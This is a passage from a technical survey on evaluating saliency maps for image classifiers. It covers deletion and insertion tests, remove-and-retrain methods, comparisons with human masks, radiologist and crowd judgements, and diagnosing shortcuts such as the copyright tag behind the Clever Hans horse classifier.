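Map A does better. If insertion used the same blank filling, map A's insertion curve would be the map B column read from the bottom up, because restoring the face first gives the same picture as hiding everything except the face. Map A's insertion score would be 0.66.

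Petsiuk and colleagues prefer these scores to overlap with a box drawn by a person, because the scores do not penalise a map for marking background that the classifier used. Their own method, RISE, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high values to the pixels that were visible when the probability was high. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE has a built-in advantage because it makes its maps by measuring how the network responds to darkened pixels, which is nearly what the deletion test measures.

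*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion gives better scores to maps that sharply pick out a few decisive regions. Insertion instead favours more spread-out maps, because secondary regions help the classifier when most of the picture is still missing.

The curves also don't have to rise or fall steadily. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph that ResNet-50 classifies as "ladybug" from a small set of its pixels. Restoring a few more pixels changes the classification to a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug". The area under such a curve depends partly on where the steps fall.

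### The trouble with blank regions

A convolutional network's filters slide over the whole grid of pixels, so a tester who removes a pixel has to put another value in its place, and the network treats that value as part of the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if they restore an oval area on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred version of the image. For deletion they use constant values, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

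*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how blank patches affect a classifier's predictions. Blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels made ResNet-50 more likely to predict a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first, and had little to do with the picture once a quarter of it was black.

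This can make a good map look no better than a random one. Jain and colleagues removed the image regions that each of four LIME maps ranked highest: ResNet-50's own map, one from an otherwise identical network with a different random start, one from a different type of network, and a random one. The removals changed ResNet-50's predictions at roughly the same rate for all four maps.

Testers can avoid this problem by using vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. The tokens exchange information through a calculation called attention, which works with any number of tokens, so the tester can drop some and run the network on the rest. When Jain and colleagues did this, dropping tokens in the order ranked by the transformer's own LIME map changed its predictions fastest, while following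 a random map had little effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar cases, in which a transformer still recognised images after losing tokens but ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions.

### ROAR: retraining after removal

One remedy for convolutional networks is to train them on images with pixels already removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which DiffROAR adapts. ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the new network does badly on the altered test images, the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones lack.

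Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the ordinary network was trained on rather than from lost information, which is why retraining matters.

Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly, even though the first features they removed were uninformative. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

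On photographs, several popular methods did worse than chance. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks on ImageNet after the removal of the top-ranked 90% of pixels, where lower is better for the map:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Plain gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
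| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

The last two methods compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains, and describes the ROAR score as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues accept that the network is different but argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

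The argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop, because other pixels may carry the same information. For example, a faithful map for the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on laterality markers would rank the markers first. If ROAR removed them, a new network could learn from the lungs or from another shortcut and might do almost as well. The map would then score poorly even though it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of removal and looking for a sharp fall in accuracy once every copy of the information is gone. This adds to the already large amount of computation ROAR requires. Their experiments used 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

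### ROAD: less conspicuous gaps

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task where the class depends on which side of the image an object is on. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out, but the network can still identify the class from the position of the blank area. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

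To see how much this happens in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% with the full images.

They explain the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered image x′,

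I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure I(x′; C | M), the information in the remaining pixel values. I(M; C) is the information in the mask's shape, and I(M; C | x′) is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the network can infer the mask from the altered image. The subtracted term is then zero, so the left side includes all the information in the mask's shape.

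The Remove and Debias (ROAD) method makes removed pixels harder to spot. It fills each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.

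Rong and colleagues compared how eight saliency methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed filling colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also had little effect on the rankings when the new filling was used. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 before. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which removes the main objection to ROAR. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

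However, tests can agree because they share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps before testing them. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

The likely reason is that a blurred map removes solid areas, while a sharp one removes scattered pixels that a network can guess from their neighbours. On a collection of bird photographs, a network retrained after a random 90% of pixels were removed was 62% accurate, but one retrained after a random rectangle of the same area was removed was only 5% accurate. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network. This bias may partly explain the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

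Inpainting uses an image generator, which can fill large gaps more convincingly. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours it because cruder masks produce unrealistic pictures. But the filled-in pixels can add evidence of their own. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rules out inpainting for classifiers that detect AI-generated images, because the generator leaves the traces these classifiers look for.

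### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much the choice of filling can matter on a medical task. Their classifier labels MRI scans of a single breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. A vision transformer processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. They trained the classifier on 792 scans and tested the maps on 116. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57%.

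The study covers seven saliency methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the attention weights, which measure how much each patch draws on the others. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine those weights with gradients for a class. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM apply the gradients to the features of each patch, but only Grad-CAM averages the gradients first.

The team removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of doing so. Black and white masking used values outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Minimum-intensity masking used the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking blocked the patch inside the transformer's attention calculation, so that it contributed nothing. These are some of the deletion scores, averaged over the three classes, where lower is better:

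| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random ranking, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two, while the random ranking's score rose from 0.355 to 0.512.

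Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches were so unlike real scans that they disrupted the classifier wherever they fell. The score of 0.355 fits this explanation, because it is close to one third, which is what a classifier would score on this average if it gave every scan the same three probabilities, since those add up to one. Attention masking adds no strange values, so removing a few random patches does little harm, and confidence falls early only if the ranking puts important patches first. Grad-CAM's score is also near one third under attention masking, but the result for the random ranking rules out removal alone as the cause.

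The order of the leading methods also changed. Gradient Attention Rollout was narrowly ahead with black masking, Grad-CAM was ahead with white and minimum-intensity masking, and they tied with attention masking. When the team counted only the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout led again, by 0.110 to 0.117. With 116 scans, gaps this small are well within the margin of error. The paper also reports GMAR's deletion score under attention masking as 0.412 in one place and 0.445 in another.

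A second problem is that deletion can favor methods that explain a specific class. Deletion tracks the classifier's confidence in one class, and Grad-CAM uses the gradient for that class, so Grad-CAM can pick out the patches that support "malignant". Attention weights are the same whichever class the user asks about. Last-layer Attention scored 0.407, well behind Grad-CAM's 0.336 (lower is better), but this does not show that attention is a worse guide to what the classifier used overall.

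For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the gradient methods that ignore the class, by averaging each method's maps over all three classes and using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's score then rose to 0.475, not far below random, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose to 0.409, about level with the attention methods. Much of the gradient methods' lead had apparently come from using class information. The averaging may also have damaged the Grad-CAM maps in other ways, and the team does not claim it is the best way to remove the class. Maps that depend on the class and maps that ignore it still need separate rankings, because they show different things.

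### The same output by a different route

Deletion and insertion measure the network's output but not how the network arrived at it. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed this by building maps solely to score well on insertion. Their program adjusts a mask until the visible part of the image gives the class as high a score as possible. It does this for five sizes of visible area, each nested inside the next, and averages the five masks into a map. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the maps consisted of scattered fragments but scored 0.849 for insertion, against 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

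Zhang and McMillan then checked which internal features produced these scores. Starting from the intact image, they switched off feature maps in the last convolutional block one by one, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the prediction most, until the probability had fallen by half. They kept those feature maps switched off, repeated the insertion test and computed

ρ = insertion score with the feature maps off / insertion score with them on

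If the visible pixels work through the features behind the original prediction, switching those features off should lower the score a good deal, and ρ should be low. ρ was between 0.38 and 0.46 for established methods on ResNet-50, and 0.82 for the optimised maps. Switching off the same number of random feature maps changed almost nothing. With the optimised maps, the classifier was therefore reaching the right class for partly masked images largely through features that had not supported the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

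They also ran the optimisation on an entirely black image, and 97.1% of the time ResNet-50 predicted the class they had requested. The image had no content for the mask to reveal, so the evidence for the class must have come from the pattern of the mask, much as an oval patch can suggest a balloon.

The proposed remedy blocks any change to the mask that would push the network's internal activations further from their values on the intact image. Its strictest form lowered ρ to 0.42 and the success rate on black images to 0.1%. The insertion score fell to 0.590, still above Grad-CAM's.

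Since ρ was much lower for the established methods, the finding is mainly a warning about maps tuned to the test. A deletion test would also have raised suspicion, because the optimised maps scored 0.207, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139. ρ also has a problem similar to that of blank pixels, because setting feature maps to zero can put the network in a state that no real image produces. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked patches instead of feature maps, ρ did not distinguish the optimised maps (0.453) from those of an established method (0.467).

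### What a good score supports

Deletion and insertion remain in common use. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report both, though they concede that the tests use images unlike any the network was trained on. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD as a check on leakage. When the most important pixels were removed first, the new method scored within about 0.001 to 0.003 of a rival on two of the three networks. Repeating the test with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.003, so we can't rank the methods from a gap that small.

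Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what to report alongside a map. A deletion score should likewise be reported with what replaced the removed pixels, the order of removal and the class being scored. Grad-CAM's score of 0.336 on the breast scans is evidence that the classifier's confidence falls faster when attention masking removes patches in the map's order than when it removes them at random. This shows sensitivity to one kind of change, not how the prediction would change if healthy tissue replaced the lesion.

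## Comparing maps with human judgement

Researchers measure how plausible a map is by comparing it with regions that people have marked as good evidence, or by showing people the map and asking them to rate it. Both approaches involve choices that can change which map looks better.

### Scoring a map against a human mask

A human mask marks each pixel as relevant or irrelevant, but a saliency map gives each pixel a score. To compute the IoU, the tester therefore has to pick a cut-off and keep only the pixels whose scores reach it. Suppose map A has the scores below and the human mask covers the four cells in bold.

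| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **10** | **7** | 4 | 1 |
| Row 2 | **6** | **3** | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the maximum is 5. Three cells reach it (10, 7 and 6), and all three are in the mask. The overlap is three cells and the combined area is four, so the IoU is 3/4, or 0.75. With a cut-off at 30% of the maximum, six cells remain. They include the whole mask and two cells outside it, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67.

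Map B has 10 in the top left cell, 4 in the other three cells of the mask and 0 everywhere else.

| Cut-off, as a share of the maximum | IoU of map A | IoU of map B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of half the maximum, map A scores three times as high as map B, even though everything map B marks is inside the mask.

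The same thing happens with real images. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested maps on PASCAL VOC, which contains everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. The boxes covered 44% of the image on average. With the cut-off at half the maximum, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 37.8%, while the team's own, more concentrated maps had 26.1%. For objects that covered less than a tenth of the image, the concentrated maps had the highest IoU of all the methods compared.

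The pointing game needs no cut-off. It counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel is in the mask, so maps A and B both score a hit. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the concentrated maps hit the box 94.7% of the time and Grad-CAM 89.0%, which reverses the order given by the IoU. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) recommends using both measures. If a classifier relies on only part of an object, a map that leaves out the rest gets a lower IoU but can still score a hit in the pointing game. However, one stray bright pixel can turn a hit into a miss while hardly affecting the IoU.

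A third measure is the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the mask. It is 26/40, or 65%, for map A and 100% for map B. A large mask can contain a large share by chance, so testers often divide the share by the fraction of the image that the mask covers. Here the mask covers a quarter of the grid, which gives 2.6 for map A and 4 for map B. A map with the same score everywhere would get 1. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call this ratio the lift, and others call it enrichment.

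None of these measures can make up for a coarse map. In a set of brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, less than one cell of the 8 by 8 grid behind the Grad-CAM maps. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the tumour on only 1.3% of these scans. Their own method, which adds a finer grid, reached 27.7% for the same classifier, so the map accounted for much of Grad-CAM's low score.

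### Ratings and the Reasonability Matrix

Rating maps doesn't require a mask, but the raters may be too generous or may not look closely. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated the usefulness of 160 maps from 1 to 5. As a check on the ratings, the maps included ten random patterns and ten made from outlines of the pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). Similar ratings for these two kinds of map would have shown that the ratings meant little.

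The choice of maps also matters. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the score cannot show whether the maps look less convincing when the classifier is wrong.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, address this by recording whether the map is reasonable and whether the prediction is correct. They call the resulting table a Reasonability Matrix. Their classifier labels photographs as showing a man or a woman, a task in which networks often pick up on nearby objects such as snowboards or kitchenware. For each Grad-CAM map, annotators answered two questions:

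1. Does the highlighted area contain the details you need to classify the person's gender?
2. Does it contain unnecessary details that have nothing to do with the classification?

A map counted as reasonable only if the answer to question 1 was yes and the answer to question 2 was no. Three annotators judged the maps for all 750 test images, and the majority decided. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.8 for each pair, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These are the counts for the baseline classifier, which had learned from labels alone:

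| | Reasonable map | Unreasonable map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 306 | 310 |
| Incorrect prediction | 33 | 101 |

The classifier was right on 616 of the 750 images (82.1%), but only 306 images (40.8%) had both a correct prediction and a reasonable map. The other 310 correct predictions, about half, came with an unreasonable map. The classifier was still right more often when the map was reasonable, on 90% of those images (306 of 339) compared with 75% of the rest (310 of 411).

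The classifier's accuracy alone would not reveal the 310 images in the top right cell. The classifier may have used a shortcut for some of them, such as a bicycle next to a man. But the matrix does not test whether the Grad-CAM map is correct, so it cannot confirm that the classifier used the bicycle.

The study also shows that IoU and human ratings can disagree. Gao and colleagues tested an Attention Branch Network, which produces its map in a separate branch. Retraining it with hand-corrected maps raised the mean IoU from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that the annotators found reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. The new maps covered more of both the person and the surroundings. The extra coverage raised the IoU, but question 2 ruled out any map that included irrelevant objects.

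Ratings are slow to collect. Participants in the main experiment took five days on average to judge four maps for each of the 750 images. A mask can be reused for every later map of the same image, which helps explain why most large comparisons use masks.

### Comparisons with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts match one another.

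All seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its mean IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was nearly 30% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Although the classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, the peak of the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time. The radiologists' own highest mean IoU for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so an IoU of 1 is not a realistic target.

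In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used the same benchmark to test two different classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which they trained on X-rays from another hospital. On 520 findings, the Grad-CAM peak was inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Some of the transformer's shortfall may be due to Grad-CAM, whose results for that network agreed poorly with those of LIME and SHAP.

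Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether plausible maps go with correct predictions. They measured each map's enrichment in the chest area and how well it separated correct positive findings from false alarms. For the convolutional network, enrichment had an AUC of 0.484 at the hospital that supplied the training images, and 0.487 and 0.618 at two other sites, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier's confidence did better at all three, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector that the team fitted at the first hospital never raised the AUC by more than 0.011.

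This is a lenient test of plausibility, because a map passes if it highlights any part of the chest. A false alarm about the lungs is usually based on something in the lungs, so its map passes too. A heatmap centred on the chest is therefore no reason to trust a particular diagnosis. The annotators in the gender study judged the content of the highlighted area, which may be why their verdicts were more closely related to whether the prediction was right.

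Some medical comparisons have found closer agreement between saliency maps and experts. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing game score of 0.91 on 912 CT images. The tasks and scoring rules differ too much to rank these results against the X-ray studies, but they show that agreement with experts is not always low.

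### Comparisons with crowds

For everyday photographs, the largest source of human maps is an online game called ClickMe. The player marks the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object, and the game shows only those parts to a neural network, which tries to name the object. The human map records how often players marked each pixel. Players mostly mark parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, and little of the background.

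In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared these maps with the input gradients of 84 networks. They computed the rank correlation for each image and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. On this scale, 100% means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

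The best score for a network without special training was 38%, for DenseNet121. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with the human maps fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but scored only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues also tried using the average of all the human maps, which is brightest near the centre, as the map for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map.

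In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, including newer ones that match or beat people's accuracy on ImageNet. Agreement peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and dropped steeply among more accurate networks. They attribute the drop to networks relying on background textures, overall image statistics and written labels.

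The choice of map may account for part of this pattern. Shah and colleagues found that feature leakage in input gradients was much weaker in adversarially trained networks, so the network at the peak may have a cleaner gradient as well as a more human way of recognising objects. Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet networks against boxes around the objects, and mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. They also report that the input gradients of transformers tend to highlight rectangular patches, which makes transformers' scores hard to compare with those of convolutional networks.

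Fine-grained noise does not fully explain the trade-off between accuracy and agreement, however. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the trade-off remained after the maps were shrunk by a factor of 16, which smooths out such noise. The more accurate networks probably do use different features from people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Whether people know where the evidence is

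All these scores treat the human mask as the right answer. The main objection is that people may not know which pixels are informative. A classifier may use real evidence that they overlooked or left outside the mask. Linsley and colleagues regard the newer networks' strategies as a defect in models of human vision, but accept that such strategies may be very valuable in biomedical image analysis.

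Brain tumours may be an example. In the scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, gliomas and meningiomas covered similar areas, but the maps' median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the tissue around them and cause swelling beyond the outline that annotators draw. There are good medical grounds for a classifier to use the swelling, but a faithful map would score lower for showing it. The team suggests this explanation but did not test it.

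In other tasks, such as Gao and colleagues' example of recognising emotions, the context is plainly evidence. A person's expression may be neutral while the background shows that they are winning a medal, and a map that marks only the face would leave out the most useful clue. Before drawing any masks, someone therefore has to decide for each task whether context counts as evidence or as bias.

Several masks can also be right for the same task. Bang and colleagues trained three networks in the same way to tell whether a person is smiling, and all three were 92% or 93% accurate. For the first network, the peak of the Grad-CAM map was on the mouth in 84% of the images. For the second, it was on the nose in 54% and on the mouth in only 0.2%. The third used both the mouth and the nose. A smile changes much of the face, so there is no obvious reason to prefer the first network, but the second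 would appear faulty if its maps were compared with a mask of the mouth.

Where people look also changes with the task. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reports where 49 people looked in 200 photographs. Some participants described the scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. The rank correlation between the two groups' average gaze maps was 0.66. Between two individuals doing the same task, it was only about 0.25 to 0.27. The right mask also depends on the question, as in the husky example from Elisha and colleagues, although gaze is not a judgement about evidence.

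The objection is much weaker against masks that mark the parts of an image that cannot be evidence. Someone who knows how a scanner label got onto an X-ray can tell that it is not a sign of pneumonia, even without knowing exactly what pneumonia looks like.

Bang and colleagues tested this kind of mask on handwritten digits with a small coloured square added in the corner. In one training set the colour matched the digit, and in the other it was random. The network trained on matching colours was 99.6% accurate when the colours matched and 46.1% accurate when they did not, so it relied on the square. Its input gradient peaked in the square for 93.7% of the test images, compared with 0% for the network trained on random colours.

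A mask of the digit separated the two networks less cleanly. The peak was on the digit in 4.8% of the images for the network that used the shortcut and in 69.9% for the sound network. The remaining 30% or so counted as misses for the sound network, but its peak in those images was on the black background, never on the square. The background may be informative, since the gaps in and around a digit help to show which digit it is. The three smile classifiers likewise had very different scores for the mouth, but none had its peak on the hair in more than 0.2% of the images.

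Ruling out regions only works for shortcuts that someone has thought of. The digit mask had the advantage here, because its score of 4.8% would have looked suspicious even if nobody had noticed the square. Neither kind of mask can expose a shortcut inside the object, such as a classifier recognising apples only by their red colour. Some shortcuts also have no region of their own to rule out, such as the way patients stood for their X-rays, which DeGrave and colleagues identified as a likely shortcut for COVID-19.

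## Finding out whether the map or the model is at fault

When a saliency map highlights an unexpected part of an image, the user has to decide whether to replace the map, repair the classifier or leave both alone. Changing the image and running the classifier again often settles the question.

### The diagnostic procedure

1. Check that the method can give a faithful map of this classifier. If the map stays the same after someone scrambles the network's weights or asks about a different class, it is no evidence about this prediction. A second map from a method that works differently, such as occlusion after a gradient map, is also worth computing.
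2. Edit the image. Remove the suspect feature, or paste it into images of other classes, and record how the prediction changes. Make the same kind of edit to random patches of the same size, because any edit can disturb a classifier.
3. Ask whether the feature would still predict the label wherever people will use the classifier. This takes knowledge of the subject and of how the images were collected.

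If the edit changes the prediction no more than the random patches do, the map is probably wrong. It may still be right if the image contains the same information twice, such as a tag in each corner, because the classifier can use the second tag when the first is removed. Pasting the feature into images that lack it avoids this problem. If the edit changes the prediction more than the random patches do, the classifier responds to the feature, and step 3 is used to determine whether the classifier or the viewer's expectation is at fault.

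The COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues studied are an example with a less obvious feature than the laterality markers. The saliency maps often marked the shoulders, where a lung infection would not show. As a second source of evidence, the team trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators often changed the brightness of the image borders, which suggested that patients were positioned differently in the two collections. For step 2, the team moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

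Step 3 was harder because the same difference in position appeared in the team's second pair of collections. Checking where the images came from gives a better warning than testing on that second pair would. In the first pair, the positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones from a single American hospital.

Performance can also drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler models lost as much performance as the original network. The drop also remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. These results left shortcuts as the best explanation.

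### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on the PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a deep network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches by their edge patterns, summarises these descriptions statistically and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision is high when the true horse pictures rank above the others.)

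The deep network's LRP maps marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the bottom left corner, over a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Researchers had used PASCAL VOC as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

When the team painted out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. The deep network's output hardly changed when the tag was removed, which shows that the edit had not damaged the picture of the horse. The map had therefore correctly shown that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and this reliance is a fault in the classifier because few horse pictures outside this dataset carry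 that website's tag.

The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats by the water around them. In a picture of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat". Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed this partly to the classifier's design. It divides the picture into fixed areas and describes each one separately, so it can easily learn that something tends to appear at the bottom. The deep network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet, which includes several horse-like and boat-like classes. Two models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same images, so finding no shortcut in one does not rule out shortcuts in the other.

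### Grouping maps with SpRAy

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut that affects a fifth of a class is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups for a person to inspect:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few others most similar to it.
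4. Find groups with many links inside them and few between them, and look at examples from each.

The fourth step uses a table W, in which W_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if not. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, and

L = D − W

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which Lv = λv for some non-zero vector v. If a group of maps has no links to the rest, the vector v with 1 for each map in the group and 0 elsewhere gives Lv = 0. So L has one zero eigenvalue for each isolated group.

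If four maps form two linked pairs, map 1 with map 2 and map 3 with map 4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for this jump, called the eigengap, in the eigenvalues of a rescaled version of L.

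SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and similar surroundings, and two on the tag, in upright and wide pictures respectively. The deep network's maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves, so the four groups reflected how the Fisher vector classifier worked rather than obvious differences between the pictures.

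SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the team had missed when looking through maps for all 20 classes. The network needs square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes against a clear sky, this produced plain blue strips, and one group of aeroplane maps was bright along the top and bottom edges.

The team then tried different fillings for the strips. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did. Adding plain strips of a suitable colour to pictures without aeroplanes raised the score. The network did rely on the strips, though they were not its main evidence for aeroplanes.

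SpRAy works best when a shortcut produces a similar pattern in some, but not all, of a class's maps. The Fisher vector classifier used water in nearly every boat picture, and its boat maps formed only weakly separated groups. A person also has to decide what each group means. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extended SpRAy to reduce this work on collections as large as ImageNet. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Anders, Weber and colleagues note that shortcuts of this kind almost always appear alongside real evidence for the class, so they have less influence than a deliberately planted trigger and are harder to detect.

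### Searching ImageNet for shortcuts

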